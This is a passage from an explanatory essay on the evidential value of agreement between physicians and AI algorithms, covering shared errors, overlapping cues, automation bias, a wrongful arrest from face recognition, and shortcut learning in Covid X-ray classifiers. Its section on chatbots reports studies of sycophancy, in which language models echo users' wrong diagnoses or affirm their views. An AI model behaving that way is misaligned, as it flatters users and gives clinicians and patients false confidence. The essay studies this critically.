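The medical evidence is mixed. *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024) tested two AI models on cancers that two radiologists had both missed. Amoei and colleagues cite it as evidence that lesions difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI. But in *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, a pilot study of 30 mammograms, the radiologists did badly on six cases and the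 AI on seven, with only one case in common. Chance alone would produce an overlap of one or two, so the results fit independence, although 30 cases could hardly rule out moderate dependence.

*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, which covers 40 rare bone and joint diseases, comes closer to the table above. A language model misdiagnosed four cases, and most of the senior physicians and most of the less experienced ones misdiagnosed the same four. The senior group got 17 cases wrong, including these four, and the model was right in all 23 that the group got right. The model and the senior group may have named different diseases in the four shared errors, so *f* for the senior group was at most 4/17, or about 0.24.

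Education is another shared source of error. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, give the example of several doctors who make the same diagnosis but attended the same poor medical course, so their agreement deserves less weight. An algorithm can also learn errors from the experts who label its training data. Suppose the radiologists who labelled the films regularly mistook a harmless scar for pneumonia. The algorithm will learn to output "pneumonia" for the scar, and a physician from the same tradition will read it the same way. They will almost always agree on those films, but their agreement is worthless as evidence. If such scars are more common in one group of patients, the shared error is also a bias. Language models learn from medical text that people wrote, and Amoei and colleagues think the models may absorb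 the rules of thumb that mislead clinicians.

Algorithms' errors still coincide more with one another than with people's errors. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four AI models judged whether images were synthetic. The correlation between which images a person and a model judged correctly was 0.26 to 0.34, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 between two models. A correlation of 1 would mean that both were right and wrong on exactly the same images. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports similar figures for errors, with 0.41 between people and a model and 0.60 between two models.

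A second algorithm is therefore likely to add less than its accuracy suggests. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) estimated a correlation of about 0.6 between the errors of models from different families. For repeated runs of one model on the same item, the correlation was typically close to 1. If a physician asks a chatbot the same question three times and it agrees with her each time, she has little more evidence than after the first reply. She can't detect this from the replies, because a panel that is unanimously wrong looks the same as one that is unanimously right (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026, *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*).

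How much a physician can add to an algorithm depends on which errors the algorithm still makes. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, compared physicians with five language models from 2024 or earlier on 2,133 written cases. When a model failed to list the right diagnosis, individual physicians listed it 30 to 38 per cent of the time. In the orthopaedic cases, a newer model made only four errors, and neither group of physicians would have corrected any of them.

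### Counting the same evidence twice

The physician and the algorithm can share good evidence as well as errors. If both respond to the same white patch, and the patch is a sign of pneumonia, their shared conclusion is correct, but the patch should still count as evidence only once. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models how much a second opinion adds in such cases.

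In their model, a question has two possible answers, which start out equally likely. The evidence consists of cues, separate pieces of information such as a white patch, a fever or a blood test. The cues are conditionally independent. The person and the AI each have some of the cues, and they may have some in common.

A cue's likelihood ratio is the probability of observing it if the patient has pneumonia divided by the probability of observing it if the patient does not. The natural logarithm of this ratio, the log-likelihood ratio, is positive if the cue favours pneumonia and negative if it counts against it. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, each party can add up the log-likelihood ratios of its own cues to get its log-odds, the logarithm of its odds that the patient has pneumonia.

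The overlap coefficient, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. If the AI has ten cues and she has four of them, λ is 0.4. Someone who knows λ and the two totals, but not the individual cues, should multiply each total by a weight and add the results. Write τ<sub>H</sub> and τ<sub>A</sub> for the capabilities of the person and the AI, which are proportional to the number of cues each has. The correct weights are

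*w*<sub>H</sub> = (τ<sub>H</sub> − λτ<sub>A</sub>) / (τ<sub>H</sub> − λ²τ<sub>A</sub>)

*w*<sub>A</sub> = τ<sub>H</sub>(1 − λ) / (τ<sub>H</sub> − λ²τ<sub>A</sub>)

When the parties are equally capable, both weights simplify to 1/(1 + λ). With no overlap, the weights are 1, so the log-odds add and the odds multiply, as in upco. As the overlap approaches 1, the weights approach one half and the rule becomes an average. Averaging is right for two doctors who relied on exactly the same evidence, although it seemed wrong for the two who had independently worked out a drug dosage.

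Suppose the physician and the algorithm are equally capable and each has log-odds of 2, a probability of about 0.88. The next table compares the correct result with that of a person who shows correlation neglect, which means she treats the two sources as independent and adds their log-odds in full.

| Overlap (λ) | Correct probability | With correlation neglect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
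| 0.5 | 0.935 | 0.982 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.982 |

At an overlap of 0.5 the correct log-odds are 4/1.5, or about 2.67. This is lower than the 3 we would get by subtracting half of one total because half of each party's cues are shared. Strong shared cues raise both totals at once, so they are a likely reason when both totals are high, and we should assume that they contributed more than half. The person who neglects the overlap expects to be wrong in about one such case in 55, but she will be wrong in about one in 15. When the overlap is complete, the match adds nothing to her own reading.

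Overlap also produces shared errors, because a misleading shared cue will mislead both parties. In this model, if the person and the algorithm are each right 80 per cent of the time and share half their cues, both are wrong in about 87 cases in 1,000, compared with 40 if they were independent. A match then raises the probability that the person is right from 0.80 to about 0.89, instead of 0.94.

### When a better algorithm makes a person worse

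Kong and colleagues also model how much the person trusts the AI. They multiply the weight she gives its evidence by a number, where 1 is full trust and anything lower is undertrust, and then examine how accurate she is after combining the two totals. If she trusts the AI fully and ignores the overlap completely, a weak AI makes her less accurate than she would be alone whenever λ is above 0.5.

For example, suppose a physician is right 80 per cent of the time, shares 90 per cent of an AI's cues, and adds the AI's total to her own. If developers improve the AI from 50 to 67 per cent accuracy, her accuracy falls from 80 to about 79 per cent, and it returns to 80 only when the AI reaches about 77 per cent. Adding the two totals doubles the weight of the shared cues, so the cues that only she has, which could have corrected the shared ones, count for relatively less.

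The loss of accuracy is small, and it comes entirely from cases where she and the AI disagree. When both totals favour pneumonia, their sum favours it too, so double counting cannot change her answer. But it does make her too confident, and she might cancel the CT scan that would have revealed the tumour.

Giving the algorithm too little weight can offset the error of ignoring overlap. In the example with log-odds of 2 and an overlap of 0.5, a person who ignores the overlap but gives the algorithm only a third of its weight arrives at 2.67, which is the correct result. Their confidence is correct only by luck, because the same habit would give the wrong result at another degree of overlap.

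The same six researchers had published a more general version of this theory a few months earlier. Amin and colleagues define the value of a source as the largest reduction in expected loss that a person could achieve by using it, whatever form the evidence takes. The benefit of AI assistance is then the value that the AI's evidence adds to what the person already has, minus a penalty for combining the two badly. Assistance does harm when the penalty exceeds the added value.

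They prove that the value an AI adds to a person's evidence can be any multiple of its value on its own, including zero. In the rare disease example, a positive result from either the physician or the algorithm alone left the patient with about an 8 per cent chance of being ill, and positive results from both raised this to 45 per cent. If doctors treat only patients whose chance is above 30 per cent, the algorithm would be useless on its own but valuable alongside the physician. An equally accurate algorithm that duplicated the physician's evidence would add nothing.

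Kong and colleagues show that overlap need not shrink as algorithms improve. Suppose a question has 100 relevant cues, the physician has 40 of them, and an AI acquires its cues at random. With 20 cues it will share about 8 with her, and with 60 it will share about 24. The expected overlap is 40% of the AI's cues in both cases. The better AI still brings more new cues, 36 instead of 12, so a person who combines the evidence correctly gains more from it. Real systems don't acquire evidence at random, and developers could train one on what people tend to miss.

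Assuming independence can become less safe as a model improves. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that combines a person's answer with a model's probabilities as if the two were conditionally independent. When the person and the model use the same features, the combined probabilities become less trustworthy as the model approaches the best possible classifier. This happens because a nearly perfect model's probabilities reflect how ambiguous each film is, which also helps predict where the physician is likely to err.

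A physician usually doesn't know exactly how good the algorithm is, and this matters more when it shares her errors. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask when she can be sure of gaining from an AI's prediction. If their errors are uncorrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, she needs only minimal assurance that the AI tracks the truth. If their errors tend to go in the same direction, the AI must be more accurate, or she must be less accurate, in proportion to the correlation. In data on forecasting and social science, Byun and Wilder found that the errors of people and language models tended to go in the same direction. Telling a model to concentrate on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

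### Whether people allow for overlap

Kong and colleagues tested their model on ChatBench, a study in which 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker was paired with one of two language models from 2024, GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Kong and colleagues used only the cases where workers had recorded an answer and their confidence in it before seeing the language model's recommendation, which left 315 workers and 2,199 pairs of answers.

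With the AI's help, the workers' accuracy rose from 61 to 82 per cent, but they gave its evidence only about a quarter of the weight a rational person would have. The estimated overlap was small, 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. If two equally capable parties with an overlap of 0.1 each have log-odds of 2, the correct combined probability is about 0.97. A person who ignored the overlap and trusted the AI as little as these workers did would reach only about 0.93. In this setting, people were more likely to gain too little confidence from agreement with the AI than too much.

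The test provides much less evidence about whether the workers were aware of the overlap. To measure awareness, Kong and colleagues compared how much weight workers gave to two AIs with different overlaps. Someone who allows for overlap should give the more redundant AI less weight, while someone who neglects it will weight both equally. These two kinds of person are hard to tell apart because, for equally capable parties, the correct weights at these overlaps are about 0.93 and 0.88, and complete neglect gives 1 for both. The data ruled out complete neglect but left a wide range of possibilities between that and full awareness. The overlap also varied by subject, from about 0.20 in mathematics to almost nothing in moral reasoning, so the results are a poor guide to what happens when a radiologist and an algorithm examine the same film.

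Other experiments suggest that people can allow for dependence when somebody points it out. Madsen and colleagues gave participants several reports supporting an unlikely claim. Participants trusted the first source less for making the claim, then regained trust as other sources agreed. When they learned that the sources had all attended a school with a poor reputation, they lowered their trust again, as they should under probability theory. A physician rarely gets such a clear warning. She may not know who labelled the algorithm's training films, and her screen doesn't show which of her cues the algorithm has already used.

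### How to measure shared errors

If the physician counts how often the algorithm agrees with her, the figure will depend on how reliable they both are as well as how dependent their readings are. If the algorithm repeats half of her errors, they agree on 90 per cent of films. Two independent readers who are each right 95 per cent of the time also agree on about 90 per cent. But when the physician and the algorithm agree, they are right 89 per cent of the time, compared with 99.7 per cent for the independent readers.

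Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement in medicine, doesn't solve the problem. It subtracts the agreement expected given how often each party gives each answer, but doesn't account for how often those answers are right. If half of the patients are ill, the two independent readers have a kappa of 0.81, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, although their errors are unrelated.

A better correction starts from accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, describe a measure called error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020. Let *c*<sub>obs</sub> be the share of cases on which the parties are both right or both wrong, and *c*<sub>exp</sub> the share we would expect if their errors were independent. Error consistency is

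(*c*<sub>obs</sub> − *c*<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − *c*<sub>exp</sub>)

For reliabilities of 80 and 90 per cent, *c*<sub>exp</sub> is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Error consistency is 0 for independent errors and (0.90 − 0.74)/0.26, or about 0.62, for the algorithm that repeats half of the physician's errors. This is the highest value possible with those reliabilities, so error consistency can be well below 1 even when the physician makes every error the algorithm makes. The measure also counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues point out that two models that are always wrong in different ways would get a perfect score. They propose a refinement that compares the models' answers and the probabilities each model assigns to them.

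A more direct way to find out what a match is worth is to estimate *s* and *f* from films with known diagnoses, which the physician reads before she sees the algorithm's output. Two wrong answers count towards *f* only if they are the same. Li and Hai measured dependence separately for cases where the right answer was yes and cases where it was no, because it can differ between them. A physician should likewise separate ill patients from healthy ones if she has enough cases.

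An audit needs a great many cases to show whether the clinician's and the model's errors are independent. Amoei and colleagues work through an audit of 1,000 cases in which only the clinician is wrong in 8 per cent, only the model in 6 per cent, and both in 1.5 per cent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.7 per cent. If the question has two possible answers, *f*, the probability that the model agrees with the clinician when the clinician is wrong, is 1.5/9.5, or about 0.16. About 1.7 per cent of matches are then false confirmations, compared with 0.8 per cent under independence. Suppose the hospital adopts the model only if the audit shows with 95 per cent confidence that shared errors are less than 1.2 times as common as they would be under independence. At these error rates, a model whose errors were independent would pass only 3 per cent of the time with 1,000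 cases, and 60 per cent of the time with 20,000.

The audit must also check the cases where the person and the algorithm agree, which researchers are tempted to skip. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, two radiologists and three algorithms assessed 3,902 head scans for bleeding. All five called 3,517 scans negative, and the researchers reviewed only the other 385, confirming 176 bleeds. If 1 per cent of the unreviewed scans showed a bleed, all five missed about 35 patients, and the study could not have detected the error. Researchers also fail to detect errors when they take the correct answers from radiologists who share the physician's habits, because they will count some false confirmations as successes.

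### Thirty-five matches in a cancer study

A Taiwanese study avoided that problem by taking its correct answers from pathologists, who examined the tissue after surgery. Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multiphase CT-Based Integrated Deep Learning Framework for Rectal Cancer Detection*, trained an algorithm to tell from CT scans whether a rectal tumour was still at an early stage (T1 or T2) or had grown through the muscle of the bowel wall (T3). Of the 46 patients in the test, radiologists staged 38 correctly and the algorithm 37. Tsai and colleagues report that the two agreed on 35 patients and were right about 33 of them, or 94 per cent.

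Their other figures imply 32 correct matches. The question had only two answers, so exactly one party was right in each of the 11 disagreements. The radiologists and the algorithm gave 75 correct answers in total. Subtracting the 11 from disagreements leaves 64, or two for each of 32 correct matches. The other 3 matches were false confirmations, so 91 per cent of the matches were correct.

Tsai and colleagues suggest that a match may give doctors reason to be more confident, and that a disagreement should prompt a further review or an MRI scan. The sample gives this some support, since the radiologists were right in 32 of the 35 matches but only 6 of the 11 disagreements. If matches were unrelated to whether the radiologists were right, a gap that large would arise by chance in only about one in 80 samples.

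The radiologists in the study made only eight errors, too few to show how far their errors and the algorithm's depend on each other. The algorithm shared three of those errors, and one or two would be expected if the errors were independent. This gives an *f* of 3/8, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.14 to 0.69. Under independence, *f* would equal the algorithm's overall error rate of about 0.20, which is within that interval. The interval also includes 0.5, the value for an algorithm that repeats half of the radiologists' errors.

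Matches on "T3" were also less reliable than matches on "early". Seven of the radiologists' eight errors were early tumours they had called T3. Based on the published totals, 18 or 19 of the 19 matches on "early" were right, but only 13 or 14 of the 16 matches on "T3" were. A T3 result can lead to chemotherapy or radiotherapy before surgery, so a false confirmation could expose a patient to unnecessary treatment. Estimating *f* to within about 0.1 would require around 90 radiologist errors, which at this error rate means testing more than 500 patients.

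## When one answer has influenced the other

An algorithm's answer and a person's answer can match because one was taken from the other. Their errors then coincide, even if the two started with separate evidence and different weaknesses. The test for this is whether the answers would still have matched if the person had been wrong. The probability that they would is *f*, and influence in either direction tends to raise it.

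In the earlier example, the physician is right on 80 per cent of films and the algorithm on 90 per cent, with independent errors. If the algorithm instead copies her answer on a randomly chosen half of the films, it agrees with her on those films whether she is right or wrong, so *s* rises from 0.9 to 0.95 and *f* from 0.1 to 0.55. A match then raises the probability that she is right from 0.80 to only about 0.87.

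If she copies the algorithm on half the films instead, her final answers improve from 80 to 85 per cent right, because the algorithm is more accurate than she is. But 60 films in 1,000 now end in false confirmation instead of 20, and her matched answers are right about 93 per cent of the time instead of 97. If one copies the other on every film, they always match, and the matched answers are only as reliable as the copied ones, which are right 80 per cent of the time if they were hers and 90 per cent if they were the algorithm's. A person who follows a good algorithm may well be right more often, but she would be wrong to count the match as further support.

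### How a suggestion changes a judgement

Psychologists call it anchoring when an initial answer or figure pulls a person's later judgement towards it. A physician who sees "pneumonia" on the screen before she examines the film may start from that answer and look for a white patch that fits it. A colleague's opinion could anchor her in the same way.

Automation bias is specific to advice from machines. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, defines it as the tendency to accept automated recommendations while disregarding contradictory information, and traces the idea to aviation research. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on chatbots in medicine, quotes Linda Skitka and colleagues' explanation that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or think hard about what they have. The article also cites a study in which clinicians accepted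 a machine's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases.

Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, tested how far radiologists follow wrong suggestions. They asked 92 radiologists to rate both breasts in 15 mammograms on a standard five-point scale of suspicion, which produced 2,760 decisions. For each breast, the radiologists could click a button to see a rating they believed came from an AI. The researchers had made up these 30 ratings, and eight were wrong, four too high and four too low.

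The radiologists were right 78 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 28 per cent when it was incorrect. Some of this gap may be due to harder images, since the correct and incorrect suggestions were for different breasts. But the radiologists mostly erred in the same direction as the suggestion, and their errors were largest where the suggestion was furthest off. A weakness shared by radiologist and algorithm is unlikely to explain these errors, because no program had produced the wrong ratings from the images.

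When the radiologists agreed with a suggestion, it was right 77 per cent of the time. The suggestions alone were right 73 per cent of the time, so the radiologists' agreement added only about four percentage points. The published figures imply that the radiologists agreed with the suggestion in about 89 per cent of their right decisions and nearly half of their wrong ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of just under 2.

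Neither explanations nor warnings made a significant difference. Some of the radiologists could open a heat map and a chart of the features that had supposedly produced the rating, and others first watched a video about the strengths or the pitfalls of medical AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a similar experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, in which experience gave partial protection. Wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists from about 80 to 20 per cent, and that of very experienced ones from about 82 to 46 per cent. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, so the radiologists had some reason to trust it.

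Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those offered ChatGPT advice containing deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those offered advice without errors. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5 per cent of the time when a support system suggested the correct diagnosis and 40 per cent when it didn't, and their confidence did not vary with whether the system was right.

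A trial in real clinics found less sign of influence. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a classifier could barely distinguish notes by physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment from notes by those who hadn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying in ordinary practice. However, the notes could also look alike because the chatbot mostly produced what the physicians would have written anyway, and the comparison did not separate out the patients the chatbot was wrong about.

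### A wrong suggestion, shown and hidden

When a physician and an algorithm give the same wrong answer, she may have followed it or she may have made the same mistake unaided. To distinguish these, researchers need to know how often the two would have matched without her seeing the output. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) provides a comparison. Thirteen family physicians in Spain each held 20 spoken consultations with virtual patients whose illnesses were hard to diagnose. An AI assistant generated suggestions in all 260 consultations, but the physicians saw them in only 140, chosen at random.

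The assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations where physicians could see it, and the physician's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of these (57 per cent). In the consultations where physicians could not see it, the suggestion was wrong in 47, and the first diagnosis matched it in 19 of these (40 per cent).

The physicians never saw the assistant's suggestions, so they could not have taken their answers from them, and those 19 matches measure shared error. The assistant's only evidence was the conversation, and the physician chose the questions. If she asked only about the heart, the assistant would have had little evidence pointing to lung disease.

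When the suggestion was visible, shared error and influence could both produce a match, so the difference between the two conditions estimates the influence. At the hidden rate, about 21 of the 29 matches with visible suggestions would have happened anyway, so someone who looked only at those 29 might overestimate deference to the AI.

Cusacovich and colleagues estimated the difference at 17 percentage points after adjusting for differences between physicians and between cases (95 per cent confidence interval −2.7 to +36.8). If showing the suggestion had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about 9 per cent of the time (*P* = .09). The data are compatible with no influence and with an influence on more than a third of these consultations. A larger trial would be needed to determine the size of the effect.

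The published counts also show how often a match was right:

| | Suggestion shown | Suggestion hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 140 | 120 |
| Matches on a right diagnosis | 73 | 47 |
| Matches on a wrong diagnosis | 29 | 19 |
| Share of consultations with a match | 73% | 55% |
| Share of matches that were right | 72% | 71% |

Matches were more common when physicians could see the suggestion, but they were no more or less reliable, because the physicians' answers matched more of both the right and the wrong suggestions. With so few matches, a real difference in reliability of ten points in either direction could easily have gone unnoticed.

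### A wrongful arrest in Detroit

Even if a person never sees an algorithm's output, it can influence her by determining what she is asked. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop in 2018, as Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times that June. A face-recognition program had compared a still from the shop's security video with a large database of photographs and returned Williams's driver's licence picture as a possible match. The police put his picture in a set of six and showed it to a security contractor, who picked him out. She had not witnessed the theft, only watched the same video. Williams was innocent but spent about 30 hours in custody.

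The police had two identifications of Williams, one from a program and one from a contractor, but both relied on his resemblance to the face in the video. The program had searched a vast number of faces for one that looked like the thief's, and the contractor then judged which of six faces looked most like the one in the video. If Williams had been the thief, she would probably have chosen him. He was not the thief, but she was still likely to choose him because the program had already selected him for his resemblance. Her *s* and *f* were both high, so her choice added very little evidence that he was the thief.

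The five other pictures were a poor safeguard because Williams had come under suspicion for his looks. A line-up tests a witness fairly when the suspect was chosen for some other reason, so that an innocent suspect is no more likely than the others to resemble the culprit. A phone record placing Williams near the shop would have been a second piece of evidence, because an innocent man's resemblance to the thief would not have produced it. When Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024, its police agreed not to arrest people based solely on a face-recognition result or on a photo line-up that directly follows one.

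### When a chatbot knows the user's answer

An X-ray classifier processes only the film, so the physician's opinion cannot affect its output. But if she writes to a chatbot, "I think this is pneumonia, do you agree?", her opinion becomes part of its input.

Chatbots tend to return the views that users give them, a tendency known as sycophancy. One likely cause is that developers train chatbots to give the kinds of reply that people rate highly, and raters tend to prefer replies that agree with them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites a study of seven families of models in which a statement such as "I believe the answer is X" led the models to agree with wrong beliefs 64 per cent of the time on average.

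Suppose a chatbot endorses the physician's answer 95 per cent of the time when she is right and 80 per cent of the time when she is wrong. In 1,000 cases it endorses 760 of her 800 right answers and 160 of her 200 wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, so its agreement raises the probability that she is right only from 0.80 to about 0.826. Its objections are rarer but more informative, since she is wrong in half of the 80 cases where it objects.

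Telling the chatbot her answer also removes the advantage of a question with many possible answers. Two independent parties seldom reach the same wrong diagnosis out of five. But a chatbot that repeats what she typed will repeat a wrong diagnosis as easily with five hundred possibilities as with five.

Some of this movement towards the user is reasonable, because a physician's opinion is evidence about the patient and an ideal reasoner would take it into account. But the reasoner's agreement would be a poor reason for her to become more confident. Her opinion would have helped to produce that agreement, so she would be counting her opinion twice.

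Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how a clinician's views affected eight models in 21 configurations, using 61 published medical cases. Each model listed possible diagnoses from the case alone, then did so again after receiving a clinician's reasoning. When that reasoning omitted the right diagnosis, the models listed it less often, by 5.4 percentage points on average. The fall was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, and negligible for Gemini 3 Pro. When an expert's reasoning included the right diagnosis, the models listed it 20.4 points more often. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that some of this gain came from models simply repeating the expert's diagnosis.

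The models lost an average of 5.4 points, but a model can remain fairly accurate while its agreement loses much of its value. After the models received the expert's reasoning, their lists shared at least three diagnoses with the expert's in 94 per cent of runs, up from 66 per cent. A clinician who saw only the second list could not tell which of those diagnoses the model would have produced without her input. Patients' opinions can have a similar effect. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, the accuracy of six models dropped markedly when simulated patients expressed biased views.

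### More confidence without more truth

A chatbot can also mislead without endorsing anything, by supplying only evidence that fits what the user already believes. Batista and Griffiths analyse this using an ideal Bayesian reasoner who has no wish to be right and does not seek out confirming evidence.

The reasoner has seen some data, *d*<sub>0</sub>, and gives each hypothesis *h* a probability *p*(*h* | *d*<sub>0</sub>). She picks one hypothesis, *h*\*, with a probability equal to her belief in it, and tells the chatbot her choice. An unbiased chatbot would ignore *h*\* and return an example drawn from the real world. With enough such examples, she would settle on the hypothesis closest to the truth. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws its example as if *h*\* were true, and she updates as though the chatbot were unbiased.

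For instance, suppose she is trying to find the rule behind some sequences of three numbers. She gives a probability of 0.8 to "even numbers rising by two" and 0.2 to "any even numbers", which is the true rule. One in ten sequences that fit the true rule rises by two. If she proposes "rising by two", the sycophantic chatbot returns a sequence like 8-10-12. She takes this to be ten times as likely if her hypothesis is true, so her odds go from 4 to 40 and her confidence from 80 to about 98 per cent. If she keeps proposing the same rule, every further example multiplies her odds by ten. An unbiased chatbot's first example would have refuted her hypothesis nine times out of ten.

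Batista and Griffiths prove that a population of such reasoners learns nothing on average. Of 100 people with her beliefs, 80 propose "rising by two" and see a sequence that fits. The other 20 propose "any even numbers", and 2 of them also see a sequence that rises by two. Those 82 people go from 80 to about 98 per cent confident in the false rule, although the chatbot never gave them a false example. The remaining 18 drop the rule altogether, so the average belief in it is still 0.82 × 0.976, or 0.80.

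The experiment used a version of a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Batista and Griffiths told 557 people that the sequence 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule, which was that all three numbers must be even. Over three rounds, participants stated their best guess at the rule and their confidence in it, and a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 gave them further sequences. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose them:

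| How the chatbot behaved | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave random sequences that fitted the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Gave sequences that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Gave sequences that confirmed the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Had no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

With a fifth version, which was told to be enthusiastic and validating, 11.8 per cent of people found the rule. People who received unbiased examples found it five times as often as people who used the ordinary chatbot. Most of them still failed, but their confidence fell sharply, so they judged their own knowledge more accurately.

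The fivefold difference is statistically clear, but it comes from an exploratory comparison. The planned comparison, between confirming and contradicting sequences, found no significant difference (8.4 against 14.1 per cent). More people in the random condition than in the others also dropped out before giving a final confidence rating. Number puzzles have low stakes, so the effect may not be the same size for a physician with a patient.

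In one of three experiments in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. Those with the affirming chatbot then rated themselves about 25 per cent more "in the right" than the others did. In the other two experiments, which used imagined conflicts, the differences were 62 and 43 per cent, although an online community had judged the person in those stories to be in the wrong.

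The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so part of the gap may come from disapproval lowering people's conviction. They still show that conviction depends heavily on which reply people receive. Telling participants that the reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not weaken its effect. Participants often described the affirming chatbots as "objective" or "fair", treating a reflection of their own view as an independent judgement, and those who considered the source objective were more strongly affected.

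### Keeping the two answers apart

A physician can keep the algorithm from influencing her reading by recording that reading before she sees the output. She then has to compare the output with her recorded answer, not her revised one. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 43 clinicians diagnosed written cases before consulting an AI. Fourteen of them had no discussion with the AI beyond typing in what the procedure required, yet all fourteen changed something in their answers after reading its analysis. Agreement between the AI and those revised answers would be weak evidence.

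Research on older detection software supports this order. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues cite studies in which a poorly performing program significantly worsened radiologists' readings of mammograms when its marks were on the screen from the start. But recording first does not reliably lead to better final decisions. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 per cent and those who answered first scored 82, a difference that was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI first did significantly better. The case for recording first is that it makes the match informative, and this rests more on the logic of *f* than on direct measurement. Recording first also cannot undo the same algorithm's influence on the physician from earlier films.

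She should also not tell the algorithm her answer, so that it does not influence the algorithm's. The evidence for this influence is more direct. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases in which the AI had received the clinician's answers with 29 in which it had not. The AI's own list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48 per cent of the first group and 3 per cent of the second. They added this small analysis after the trial, but the difference is very large, and it arose even though the system was designed to assess cases independently. Nearly all the clinicians who had answered first said that seeing the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their own diagnoses.

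Lopez and colleagues found that telling a model the clinician was uncertain restored the accuracy lost to misleading input, in all three models they tested this way. That may improve the advice, but the clinician's answer is part of the input, so their agreement is still not independent. Her view can also reach the algorithm indirectly, through a leading question or a request form that reads "suspected pneumonia". It may also come from earlier in the conversation, since long exchanges can lead a model to mirror a user's views, according to MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* (2026).

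If she never shared her reasoning, she would lose the improvement that Lopez and colleagues saw when models received an expert's ideas. She can instead ask for an assessment of the case alone in a new conversation and save it before sharing her own view for discussion. The saved assessment is the one to compare with her recorded answer. Both could still contain the same error, a risk that also applied to the Spanish physicians who never saw the AI's suggestions.

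## Whether the algorithm responds to genuine indicators or to spurious correlations

Even if a physician records her reading of a chest X-ray first and hides it from the algorithm, their agreement may have little to do with the patient's lungs. The algorithm's output might depend on the patient's position or on the lettering in the corner of the film. Researchers found that kind of dependence in classifiers that seemed able to detect Covid-19.

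### The Covid X-ray classifiers

In 2020 several research groups reported classifiers that detected Covid accurately in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) tested whether such classifiers had learned to recognise the disease.

Many developers had taken their Covid chest X-rays from one source and their other X-rays from another. DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt a typical collection, with 408 Covid X-rays from an online repository of figures from scientific papers and images from the web, and 112,120 X-rays without Covid from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of lettering, would separate the Covid patients from the others perfectly. A classifier could therefore score well by telling the sources apart, without learning anything about Covid.

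DeGrave and colleagues trained a standard image classifier on this collection. It did very well on further films from the same two sources, but lost half of its predictive performance on films from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. The researchers tested two possible explanations. One was that a simpler model might have learned fewer accidental patterns, but the simpler models they tried had the same problem. The other was that some of the Spanish patients had a positive laboratory test but may have had no visible sign of Covid in their lungs. The gap remained when the researchers counted only films on which a radiologist had noted such signs.

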